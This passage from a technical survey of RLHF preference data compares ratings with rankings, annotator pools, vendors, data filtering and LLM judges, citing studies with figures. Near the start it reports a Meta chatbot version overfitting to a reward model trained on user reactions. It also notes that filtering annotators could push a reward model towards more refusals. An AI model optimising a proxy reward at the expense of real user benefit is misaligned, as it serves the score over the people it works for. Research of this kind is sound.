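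- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied with the activity, for example between romantic roleplay and image generation. A model could predict reactions by recognising the activity without judging the reply.
- The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Meta tracked each new chatbot with two reward models, one trained on users' conversations and the other on conversations with internal testers. The first scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but the second did so in only 43.7%. The release failed in the live test, where a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had overfitted to the reward model trained on users' conversations. They now treat a large gap between the two models' win rates as a warning, and aim to keep a new version's win rate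 below 65% on each. They still use predicted thumbs-up reactions, but only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers in rejection sampling.

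## Asking for ratings instead of rankings

A thumbs-up differs from a paid annotator's choice in who gives it, and also in judging one reply instead of comparing two. Developers who pay for labels can likewise ask for either a *rating* of a single answer, such as a score from 1 to 7, or a *ranking*, which here means a choice between two answers. They can easily convert ratings into preference pairs by treating the higher-rated answer as the preferred one, so a dataset can contain both kinds of label.

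In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether ratings and rankings give the same preferences. They took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and hired 26 workers on Mechanical Turk. Thirteen workers rated the 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. The other 13 saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. Four workers labelled each item, giving 4,000 ratings and 2,000 choices. Both groups had the same guidelines, which were to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and to use their own judgement. GPT-3.5 also labelled about 42,000 pairs in both formats.

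### How often ratings and choices disagreed

The researchers combined three workers' labels for each item and compared the results.

| Ratings compared with choices | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats therefore gave different results on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. (The paper's main text swaps these two figures.) Most of these differences involved a tie in one format. Ties were more common with ratings, making up 40.8% of human results compared with 30.9% for choices. When both formats gave a clear preference, the human preferences were opposite about a third of the time.

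People also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the combined choices of the other three, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between ratings and choices was 40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1%. Changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the worker. The comparison slightly understates the effect of the format, since a label from three people should be more stable than a label from one.

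Both sources labeled the same 500 pairs, but they used different people as well as different formats, so the human results can't show the effect of the format alone. The GPT-3.5 results avoid this problem because the same model gave both the ratings and the rankings. GPT-4 also disagreed with itself on 50% of pairs in a smaller test.

### Why the order can reverse

Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their labels. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, following a long list of rules. Three annotators rated the first answer 4, 4 and 5 because it followed some of the rules. Three others rated the second answer 2, 1 and 2, and listed the rules it broke. But two of the three annotators who saw both answers preferred the second. One wrote that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" and found the first boring in comparison.

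The explanations suggest that people rating a single answer mostly check it against the task, while people comparing two answers look for differences between them. This doesn't reliably favour any one quality. According to the paper's abstract, people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy in direct comparisons. In this example, the denser answer had the lower ratings but won the comparison.

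Comparing answers can also expose a mistake. In an invented example, a user asks how long to soft-boil an egg. Answer A says only "six minutes". Answer B says twelve minutes, then explains how to cool and peel the egg. An annotator who sees only A gives it a 4 because it is correct but brief. Another, who sees only B, gives it a 5 for thoroughness without questioning the time. An annotator who sees both answers can easily tell that the times conflict. If she checks them, she finds that twelve minutes makes a hard-boiled egg, takes two points off B and prefers A by 4 to 3. A reward model trained on the separate ratings would learn to score B higher, while one trained on the direct choice would learn to score A higher.

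The order can also reverse because people use rating scales differently. If a strict annotator rates A and a lenient one rates B, B may get the higher score even though both people would choose A. A direct choice avoids this because the same person judges both answers.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured this advantage by having the same people use both formats. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement was 0.795 with choices and 0.697 with ratings, where 1 means that all the experts ranked the paintings identically. It remained higher with choices when the researchers equalised the number of judgements in each format. Ratings were still useful for placing the paintings on a common scale, since choices alone show only which of two paintings is better.

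Higher agreement does not prove that choices are better labels, because a comparison can lead everyone to notice the same trivial difference. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that AI judges gave more weight to unimportant differences in tone or style when they compared answers directly.

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose one option but give another a higher number. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use this research to argue that annotators often construct a preference during the task instead of reporting one they already had. If so, neither ratings nor rankings necessarily reveal a single true preference, particularly when the question concerns values or the answers are close. Bansal and colleagues' human data fit the point about close answers. The two answers' ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points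 when ratings and choices favoured the same answer, and 1.28 points when ratings favoured one answer and choices the other.

### The better model depends on the test

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, because the human dataset was too small for training. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B answers to each of 553 new instructions, and evaluators judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

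When people chose directly between answers, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of comparisons without a reward model, 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When people rated each answer separately, the ratings model improved on plain Alpaca-7B by 5.0 points and the choices model by 4.3. The choices model's 5.9-point lead in the first evaluation thus became a 0.7-point deficit in the second. With 553 instructions, a 0.7-point difference is well within chance, so the human results show that the lead disappeared, but not clearly that it reversed.

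The reversal was clearer when GPT-3.5 did the evaluation. The next table gives win rates against DaVinci-003 for reward models built on RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model.

| Evaluation format | Trained on ratings | Trained on ratings converted to pairs | Trained on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 47.7% | 46% | 42.0% |
| Direct choices | 43.9% | 45% | 47.3% |

Models trained on ratings usually learn to predict the score, which requires a different loss function. But the researchers trained on the converted ratings with the same loss as on the choices, and the order still reversed, so the loss function can't be the whole explanation. A developer who evaluates only in the format used for training could easily conclude that this format produces the better model.

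### Reward models trained on human ratings and choices

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared the two formats using human labels for training. Nvidia's annotators rated each of two answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. This is much closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, but here the same person gave the ratings and the preference in one sitting, with both answers on screen.

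The direct choices still added information. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. The model trained on choices scored 91.5% with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, and 92.7% when stronger preferences counted for more. Training on ratings and then on choices raised the score to 93.7%, while using ratings converted into choices for the second stage gave 92.9%. These small differences are weak evidence, partly because the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report.

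*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) later found much larger differences with the same data. It trained reward models from 40 language models with up to about 10 billion parameters, and 37 of them scored higher on RewardBench when trained on ratings than on choices. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 83.2% with ratings and 68.7% with choices. But the loss function changed along with the labels, and Bradley-Terry training was unstable and prone to overfitting. The training method probably explains much of the gap, since the two formats performed almost equally well in the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

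Few experiments train reward models on both formats. None of these three collected human ratings and choices in separate sessions, trained a reward model on each, and tested both models on both formats. It is therefore unclear how much accuracy a developer loses by training on human ratings when the target is human choices.

### Ties, order, scales and questions

**Ties.** Wang and colleagues did not let annotators call two answers equally good, so that annotators would look harder for differences. They excluded from training the 22% of pairs on which the annotators' preferences roughly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues allowed ties but told workers to use them sparingly, and also excluded tied pairs from their Bradley-Terry training. Neither study compared forced and optional choices on the same pairs. A developer who forces a choice and keeps every label will train on some preferences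 that are effectively random.

Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the answer shown second in 41.6% of pairs and the one shown first in 36.5%. This may not be an effect of order, since stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Bansal and colleagues' data allow a check, because some of their workers rated answers separately and could not see an order. Those workers favoured the second answer in 30.0% of pairs and the first in 29.1%, while workers who saw both answers favoured the second in 37.1% and the first in 32.0%. The larger gap among workers who saw both could be a small order effect, but with 500 pairs it could also be chance. GPT-3.5 was far more sensitive to order, changing its choice in 47.1% of pairs when it saw them in both orders. The researchers recorded these cases as ties.

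In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate how positive or negative 100 Amazon product reviews were, using a seven-point scale, a slider from 0 to 100 or a blank line on which they clicked a position. Reliability, the share of variation in individual ratings that came from the reviews and not from the raters or random error, was 0.74 for the seven-point scale and the slider but 0.64 for the blank line. Asking about positive and negative feelings separately lowered it to 0.60 for the seven-point scale and 0.65 for the slider. Averaging ten ratings per review raised reliability to at least 0.92 in every format, so the format matters most when a developer buys only one label per answer. Judging the mood of a review is simpler than judging an AI's answer, so these effects may differ in size there.

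In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short drives in a simple computer game. The car lost a point for every move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. A person could prefer the drive that had earned more points so far or the one that showed better decisions. Training people to use one of these standards brought their choices close to that standard, although the game's rewards stayed the same. Changing only the wording of the question also shifted choices, but the effect was significant only in some settings. Annotators could disagree about a chatbot's unfinished work on a long task because some judge its progress so far and others judge its latest decisions.

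Time limits might matter too. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but this is an inference from research on human judgement, not a measured effect on a reward model.

### Giving annotators sources and tools

Annotators can also judge differently if the interface lets them check facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested this by training reward models on labels from three set-ups, with the same annotators labelling a different but similar set of pairs in each. The starting reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

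| What annotators could use | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also guidelines and notes on the task and the qualities wanted | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and advanced language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before this test, the researchers trained reward models on the three sets of pairs, and the models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain is therefore too small to be meaningful, but differences between the sets are unlikely to explain the 3.2-point gain.

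The experiment did not separate the effects of search engines from those of language models. Search may have helped annotators catch factual errors, or they may have adopted the language models' opinions, so labels that a developer records as human can partly reflect an AI's judgement.

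## Changing the annotators or the vendor

New annotators do not always make a reward model much less accurate. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on four groups' choices, and measured how well it predicted the fifth group's choices. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by contractors whose data they had not been trained on, and 72.4% of choices by contractors whose data they had.

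The 2.8-point gap is larger than the margins of error (0.9 and 0.4 points), so it is probably real. But it is small compared with the disagreement among the contractors, who made the same choice as each other only 72.6% of the time. A reward model therefore matched the choices of contractors whose data it wasn't trained on almost as often as contractors matched each other.

### New people chosen in the same way

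OpenAI chose and instructed all five groups in the same way, which may explain much of this result. Candidates took a screening test in which they ranked answers, flagged sensitive text and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers graded the written answers and looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements on the other tasks. People with very different standards were unlikely to pass. Those who passed then learned OpenAI's standards through training, detailed instructions and a shared chat room where they could ask about difficult cases. Because every group had the same screening and guidelines, the experiment can't show how much either contributed.

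The contractors were of several nationalities, however. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Careful selection and shared instructions may be able to produce fairly uniform labels from people with different backgrounds.

Accuracy may also have been much lower for one of the five groups, which the average would hide.

OpenAI also hired labellers from the same vendors without screening them. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened contractors did, but they took no part in the reward model test. InstructGPT's answers were also so much better than GPT-3's that groups with quite different tastes could prefer them. The unscreened labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened ones did. This counts somewhat against screening as the explanation for the small gap, though the two groups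 may have judged different answers.

### How groups rate the same answers

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited a much broader pool and did not select people for agreeing with the researchers. The 1,095 participants, in the United States and Germany, rated answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers, drawn at random from a common set of 1,761, for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. They rated each quality on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each answer had about three raters on average.

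Everyone drew from the same set of texts, though the German participants read translations, so differences between groups should come from the raters and not from the texts. A regression estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. The table lists the statistically significant effects. An *odds ratio* of 0.82 means the odds of giving a higher rating were 18% lower. The last column shows how often a group would agree with a statement if the comparison group agreed 50% of the time.

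| Group | Compared with | Quality of the answer | Odds ratio | Would agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
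| Aged 51 to 60 | Aged 18 to 30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

The paper's abstract describes the first of these results as men rating responses "18% less toxic", which sounds larger than a difference between 50% and 45%.

Most of the characteristics made no clear difference. The regressions estimated 70 effects (14 characteristics for each of five qualities), and only the seven in the table were significant. All seven had p-values of 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average in 70 tests, so the seven are unlikely to be mostly due to chance. Living in Germany instead of the United States had no significant effect on any of the five qualities. Replacing American raters with German ones might therefore change little on this task, while changing the balance of men and women could matter more.

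People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity ratings within each group the researchers compared. Knowing a rater's group therefore helps little in predicting any one rating, even if the group shifts the average over thousands of ratings.

The material was also unusual, because the answers came from a language model without safety training, and some of the instructions were to answer as someone who believed in patriarchy or who voted Republican. Men and women, or liberals and conservatives, might disagree less about answers to a coding question.

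#### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues next used the ratings to train chat models with DPO. They used equal numbers of ratings from each group being compared and repeated each comparison on seven language models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings showed emotional awareness 4.9 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

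Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as *more* emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. One possible reason is that training on ratings from people who are already satisfied with the answers changes a model less.

The judge may also have had a different idea of emotional awareness from that of Black participants. Ali and colleagues had two experts check the judge on 50 answers, with 85% agreement, but did not ask the groups to assess the finished models. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might do better than its rival by those participants' standard. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of raters can change a chat model, but not that a model trained on one group serves another group worse. It also included no reward models, so a transfer gap can't be calculated from it.

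### What happens to disagreement

Developers usually combine several people's ratings before training, and the method they use can remove differences between annotators. Ali and colleagues compared several methods on the toxicity ratings. They also merged the five rating options into three, or into two ("agree" and "disagree"). The table shows how much training on each version of the data reduced toxicity compared with an untrained model.

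| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five options | −0.242 |
| Every rating, three options | −0.225 |
| Every rating, two options | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

A rating scale with five options worked 22% better than one with two. However, the researchers derived the shorter scales from the same five-point ratings, dropping the neutral ratings for the two-option version. The result therefore shows the effect of discarding information after collecting it. People who saw only two options might have used them differently. The result also can't be used to choose between ratings and rankings.

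Using every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Some of this advantage probably comes from having more data, since each answer then had about three ratings instead of one. Keeping only the answers that raters fully agreed on left about 260 of the 1,761, because raters disagreed at least slightly on about 85% of them.

Averaging and majority voting are fairer to compare, because both leave one label per answer. Averaging did clearly better, which suggests that the disagreement contained useful information. But majority voting is a weak method with three raters and five options, because all three often choose different options. The researchers broke such ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than choosing a random rating.

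Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing a single winner can hide other answers that people also find acceptable. For example, Malaysia's year of independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when the federation of Malaysia formed. Twenty Malaysian participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one answer.

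The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it may seem, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judgement were random, with an independent 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more answers with majority support. The 79% could therefore arise simply because people found most answers acceptable, although their written reasons do show some coherent local perspectives.

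Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A Bradley-Terry model scores every answer, so it doesn't have to discard the runner-up. But it is trained only on which answer people preferred, so its scores don't show whether they would have been happy with both.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Some disagreement comes from people who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. One PRISM participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that asked for much the same thing in different words.

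These are extreme examples, but smaller contradictions were common. In PRISM, the researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. In 20% of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

A developer might respond by removing the least consistent annotators. To study the consequences, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

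inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of their ratings.

The random sets contain the same number of ratings as the theme. A ratio near 1 means someone's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. A ratio of 0.5 means they vary half as much within the theme.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. The paper reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

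An appendix gives smaller numbers for what seems to be the same analysis. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the majority on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. If the analysis covered all 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 would be 11%, and the two counts together would be almost 19%. The 18.6% may therefore combine both comparisons, in which case removing the inconsistent annotators alone had a smaller effect.

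Filtering out inconsistent annotators mainly changes the labels of prompts that annotators are closely divided on. Suppose 55% of consistent annotators and 40% of inconsistent ones consider a prompt harmful, and the two groups are equally large. A five-person panel drawn from everyone has a 45% chance of labeling the prompt harmful by majority vote, while a panel drawn only from consistent annotators has a 59% chance. If 95% of both groups considered the prompt harmful, the filter would not change the panel's chance of labeling it harmful.

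#### Consistency is not accuracy

The ratio has a serious weakness as a measure of quality, because two prompts with the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone might reasonably rate a question about preventing self-injury at 10 and a request for self-injury instructions at 95. Another person who rated both at 95 because the subject is alarming would look more consistent within the theme. This could partly explain why consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings. Asking people to rate identical prompts twice would avoid the problem, but PluriHarms contains no repeats.

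Removing the inconsistent half of the annotators would also leave a pool that is stricter about harm, and a reward model trained on their labels could learn to prefer refusals more often. That might suit a developer who wants a cautious chatbot, but it would change the labeling standard as well as reduce noise. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, so they leave open whether filtering or down-weighting annotators improves one.

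Developers could not easily recruit more consistent annotators by selecting on background. In a regression on 97 PluriHarms annotators, gender, ethnicity, age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. About half of the remaining variation was between themes, and only 11% was between annotators. Someone may rate consistently on one theme and erratically on another, so excluding that person would discard good labels.

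This is compatible with the group differences that Ali and colleagues found, because men can rate answers as less toxic than women do and still be equally consistent.

### Strain during the work

A developer can keep the same annotators and still get different labels if the work affects how they judge. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that prolonged stress or distress might shift people's preferences, for example towards answers that offer strong emotional support. The idea fits into the Bradley-Terry model. If s is a rater's state, such as rested or strained, the preference rate that a reward model learns is

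average P(A preferred to B) = Σ Pr(s) × P(A preferred to B in state s),

where the sum runs over all the states. Suppose raters choose the more comforting of two answers 50% of the time when rested and 65% of the time when strained. If they give 40% of their labels under strain, the overall rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 65% = 56%. A reward model trained on these labels would rank the comforting answer first, though rested raters are indifferent.

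As with the two annotator pools in the earlier example, collecting more labels would not help. Comparing annotators with each other might not reveal the problem either, since people with the same workload could all shift in the same direction.

So far this is a hypothesis. The paper makes five testable predictions and describes a plan for a pilot study, but it gives no evidence that strain has changed any preference labels. Most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation, where people look at disturbing material for long periods. That evidence may also apply to preference labeling if the same workers later compare chatbot answers, or if the answers themselves are distressing, but less is publicly known about that kind of work.

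The proposed audit examines the style of publicly available chatbots, including how quickly and strongly they validate a user's feelings. That style could have many other causes, since rested users may also like being comforted and developers may call for warmth in their guidelines. A more direct test would be to have the same annotators judge the same pairs early and late in a shift. Developers would need to record working hours and previous tasks, which preference datasets rarely include.

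### Two vendors in one dataset

A vendor can affect labels through the people it recruits, the training it gives them and the work it rejects. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes these steps in a project with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Nvidia divided the work between two vendors by type of task.

| Type of task | Vendor | Extra requirement for annotators | Preference pairs |
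|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | None | 18,638 |
| Science and mathematics | Scale AI | A relevant degree | 4,918 |
| Code | Scale AI | Experience in software engineering | 8,857 |
| Languages other than English | Translated | Fluency in the language | 8,063 |

Three to five people independently judged each pair. They chose from six options, ranging from one answer being much better to the other being much better, or marked neither answer as valid. They explained their choice in a sentence or two. Nvidia encouraged them to check facts online but banned them from using language models.

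Developers are turning to specialists to label data because fewer people can judge chatbots' answers as the tasks get harder. *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, either directly or through vendors, although they had the strongest language models. Switching from generalists to specialists usually changes the prompts as well. This gives a developer a reason to retest an old reward model, but it is not evidence that the model has failed.

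#### How filtering removed dissent

Nvidia discarded any pair that at least one person had marked as having no valid answer. For the rest, it kept the three ratings closest to each other, as it had for HelpSteer2. It then excluded pairs whose three ratings differed by more than two points, and averaged and rounded the ratings for each remaining pair. Pairs with an average of zero stayed in the public dataset, but Nvidia did not use them to train reward models.

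Under these rules, every pair used for reward model training had three remaining annotators who preferred the same answer. The options run from −3 to 3 with no zero, so three ratings that disagree on which answer is better can stay within two points of each other only if all of them are −1 or 1. Two ratings of 1 and one of −1 average 0.33, which rounds to zero, so the pair is excluded.

Nvidia's filtering makes the labels cleaner, and reward models trained on them achieved the best results of their time on two public benchmarks. But the filtering also hides disagreement between annotators in the training labels, and it is part of the reason Nvidia reports such high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect).

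#### Cautious and confident labels

Ratings from Scale AI's annotators clustered around "better" in both directions, with fewer near the middle, while those from Translated's annotators clustered around a tie.

Nvidia's researchers offer two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgements. Or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the two answers to each prompt differed less in quality. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023. Models were weaker then, and users may have asked for simpler things in other languages.

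The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet Scale AI's annotators gave firm judgements on them, so the older source of prompts can't fully explain the difference. Code may be easier to judge firmly, because a mistake can make an answer useless, while two translations of a letter may both be fine. The guidelines also required code annotators to check comments and coding style, while the other group had to check whether the answer was in the right language. Because the tasks, annotators and instructions all differed, the dataset can't isolate the effect of the vendor.

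A difference in how strongly two vendors' annotators state their preferences could still affect a reward model. The standard Bradley-Terry loss uses only which answer won, so "slightly better" and "much better" count equally. But if a developer weights each pair by the strength of the preference, the vendor with more confident annotators has more influence on the model. Cautious annotators' ratings also average out to scores that round to zero more often, so their vendor contributes fewer training pairs. Both effects could occur even if the two vendors' annotators always agreed on which answer was better.

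HelpSteer3 and Llama 2 both note differences between vendors, but neither provides a controlled comparison. For that, two vendors would need to label the same set of pairs under the same guidelines and through the same interface. Each vendor would also need to label some pairs twice with different staff, because two teams from the same vendor may disagree almost as much as teams from different vendors.

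## When a language model supplies the labels or does the judging

A developer can also have a language model label the preference pairs. For tracing where the labels came from, the model counts as another annotator, with its own version, prompt and usually a *rubric*, a written description of what each score means. A new version is like a change of staff and a new rubric like a change of guidelines. Either change takes minutes, so developers can easily make one without recording it.

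### How GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback

GPT-4 supplied all the labels in the dataset described in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers gave it a description of each score and all four answers to a prompt together, and required it to explain its scores.

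The answer with the higher average across the four scores counts as preferred, so the label depends on how the scores are weighted. Suppose answer A gets 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction-following and 3 for each of the other two, while answer B gets 3, 4, 5 and 5. B wins by 4.25 to 4. If helpfulness counted three times, A would win by 4.33 to 3.83 with the same scores from GPT-4.

GPT-4 also critiqued each answer on its own and gave it one overall score, so the dataset has two sets of labels from the same annotator for the same answers. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on each set, mixed with the same three datasets of human preferences. On test pairs from those three datasets, the two models' accuracies differed by at most one point. On WebGPT, a human-labelled dataset that neither had trained on, the model trained on the four separate scores reached 65.2% and the model trained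 on the overall scores reached 62.0%. The human data in both training sets may have masked the difference on the other tests. The researchers suggest that separate scores are more precise, or that seeing four answers together made GPT-4's scoring more consistent, but the experiment changed both and can't show which mattered.

### Human labels as a guide for model labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used both people and language models to select 26 million pairs from 40 million public ones. In the first stage, people labelled some "gold" pairs, using the search engines and other tools described earlier. Language models labelled more pairs, called "silver", and their prompts included similar pairs that people had already judged. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones.

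They then fetched new pairs similar to the gold pairs, with more for those the reward model got wrong or got right with less confidence. Each pair it got wrong led to eight new ones. Each pair it got right led to 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability it gave the correct choice, so a pair with p = 0.7 led to three. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

The second stage used no human annotators. One of its filters kept a pair only if the original label agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified pairs alone, and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

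Several experiments tested the effect of data quality separately from quantity. In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a single round of the first stage, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points compared with giving them no such examples.

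"Quality" here partly means agreement with Skywork's annotators. The original pairs came from more than 40 sources, and the filters favoured labels that fitted one team's standard. When the researchers added discarded pairs to the training data with their labels swapped, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. If the benchmark items had not leaked into the training data, most of those pairs' original labels were probably wrong by the benchmarks' standards.

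### When the judge gets a new version

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested what happens when a developer updates a judge but not its prompt. The old and new versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals.

| Update | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
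| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each one. This is the most serious failure, and it does not show in the averages. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the model could still tell good code from bad. A model version that works with one prompt and task may therefore fail with another.

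A uniform shift in scores distorts preference labels only if different versions of the judge score the two answers, as when a strict annotator rates one and a lenient annotator rates the other. A change in how the answers rank is worse, because it reverses labels and no rescaling can undo it. Zhang and Yang found that the best single rescaling of the old scores explained less than 8% of the variation in score changes between proposals.

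Newer versions of a judge model do not reliably agree more with people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges' essay scores with human scores across five updates, and agreement clearly changed in four. It rose by 0.03 to 0.06 (in weighted kappa) from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 from 4.5 to 4.6. The researchers reached these models through a hosting service, so changes to the service could have contributed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges of increasing size, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The only robust gain from one size to the next was between 1.7 and 4 billion.

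The format of a judge's reply can change its verdict. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) asked one judge for its verdict in two formats, a short block of structured text and a bare symbol. The two verdicts matched on only 47.2% of 500 items. Among the rest, the verdict moved from the first answer to the second on 146 items and the other way on only 3.

### Scalar and generative reward models in 2024

A judge can also learn from preference pairs. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) compared such judges with standard (*scalar*) reward models, all built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on UltraFeedback. They trained the best judge by having it write out its reasoning before each verdict, then using DPO to favour reasoning that led to the dataset's label over reasoning that didn't.

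| Model | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, verdict only | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Untrained judge, reasoning first | 67.8% | 75.2% (77.8% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Scalar reward model | About 73–74% | Below 78.9% |
| Trained judge, verdict only | About 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Trained judge, reasoning first | 73.9% | 81.9% |

The trained models scored almost the same on UltraFeedback but differed on RewardBench. The difference was larger when the researchers trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, coding and logic problems. The scalar model reached about 94% on UltraInteract but did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions. The judge that reasoned first scored 90.2% on UltraInteract and 87.2% on the reasoning questions.

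Writing out reasons was not enough to make a judge transfer well. In another version, the researchers first gave the model the correct label, then had it write a justification and trained a judge on these justifications. This judge matched the best judge on UltraFeedback but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench.

These results cover models from 2024 and do not show that scalar reward models must transfer poorly. A year later, *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained a scalar model from the same Llama model on its curated pairs, and the trained model scored 96.4% on RewardBench. RewardBench differs from UltraFeedback in its prompts and answers as well as its labels, so neither result isolates a change of annotator.

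### A fine-tuned judge learns one grading scheme

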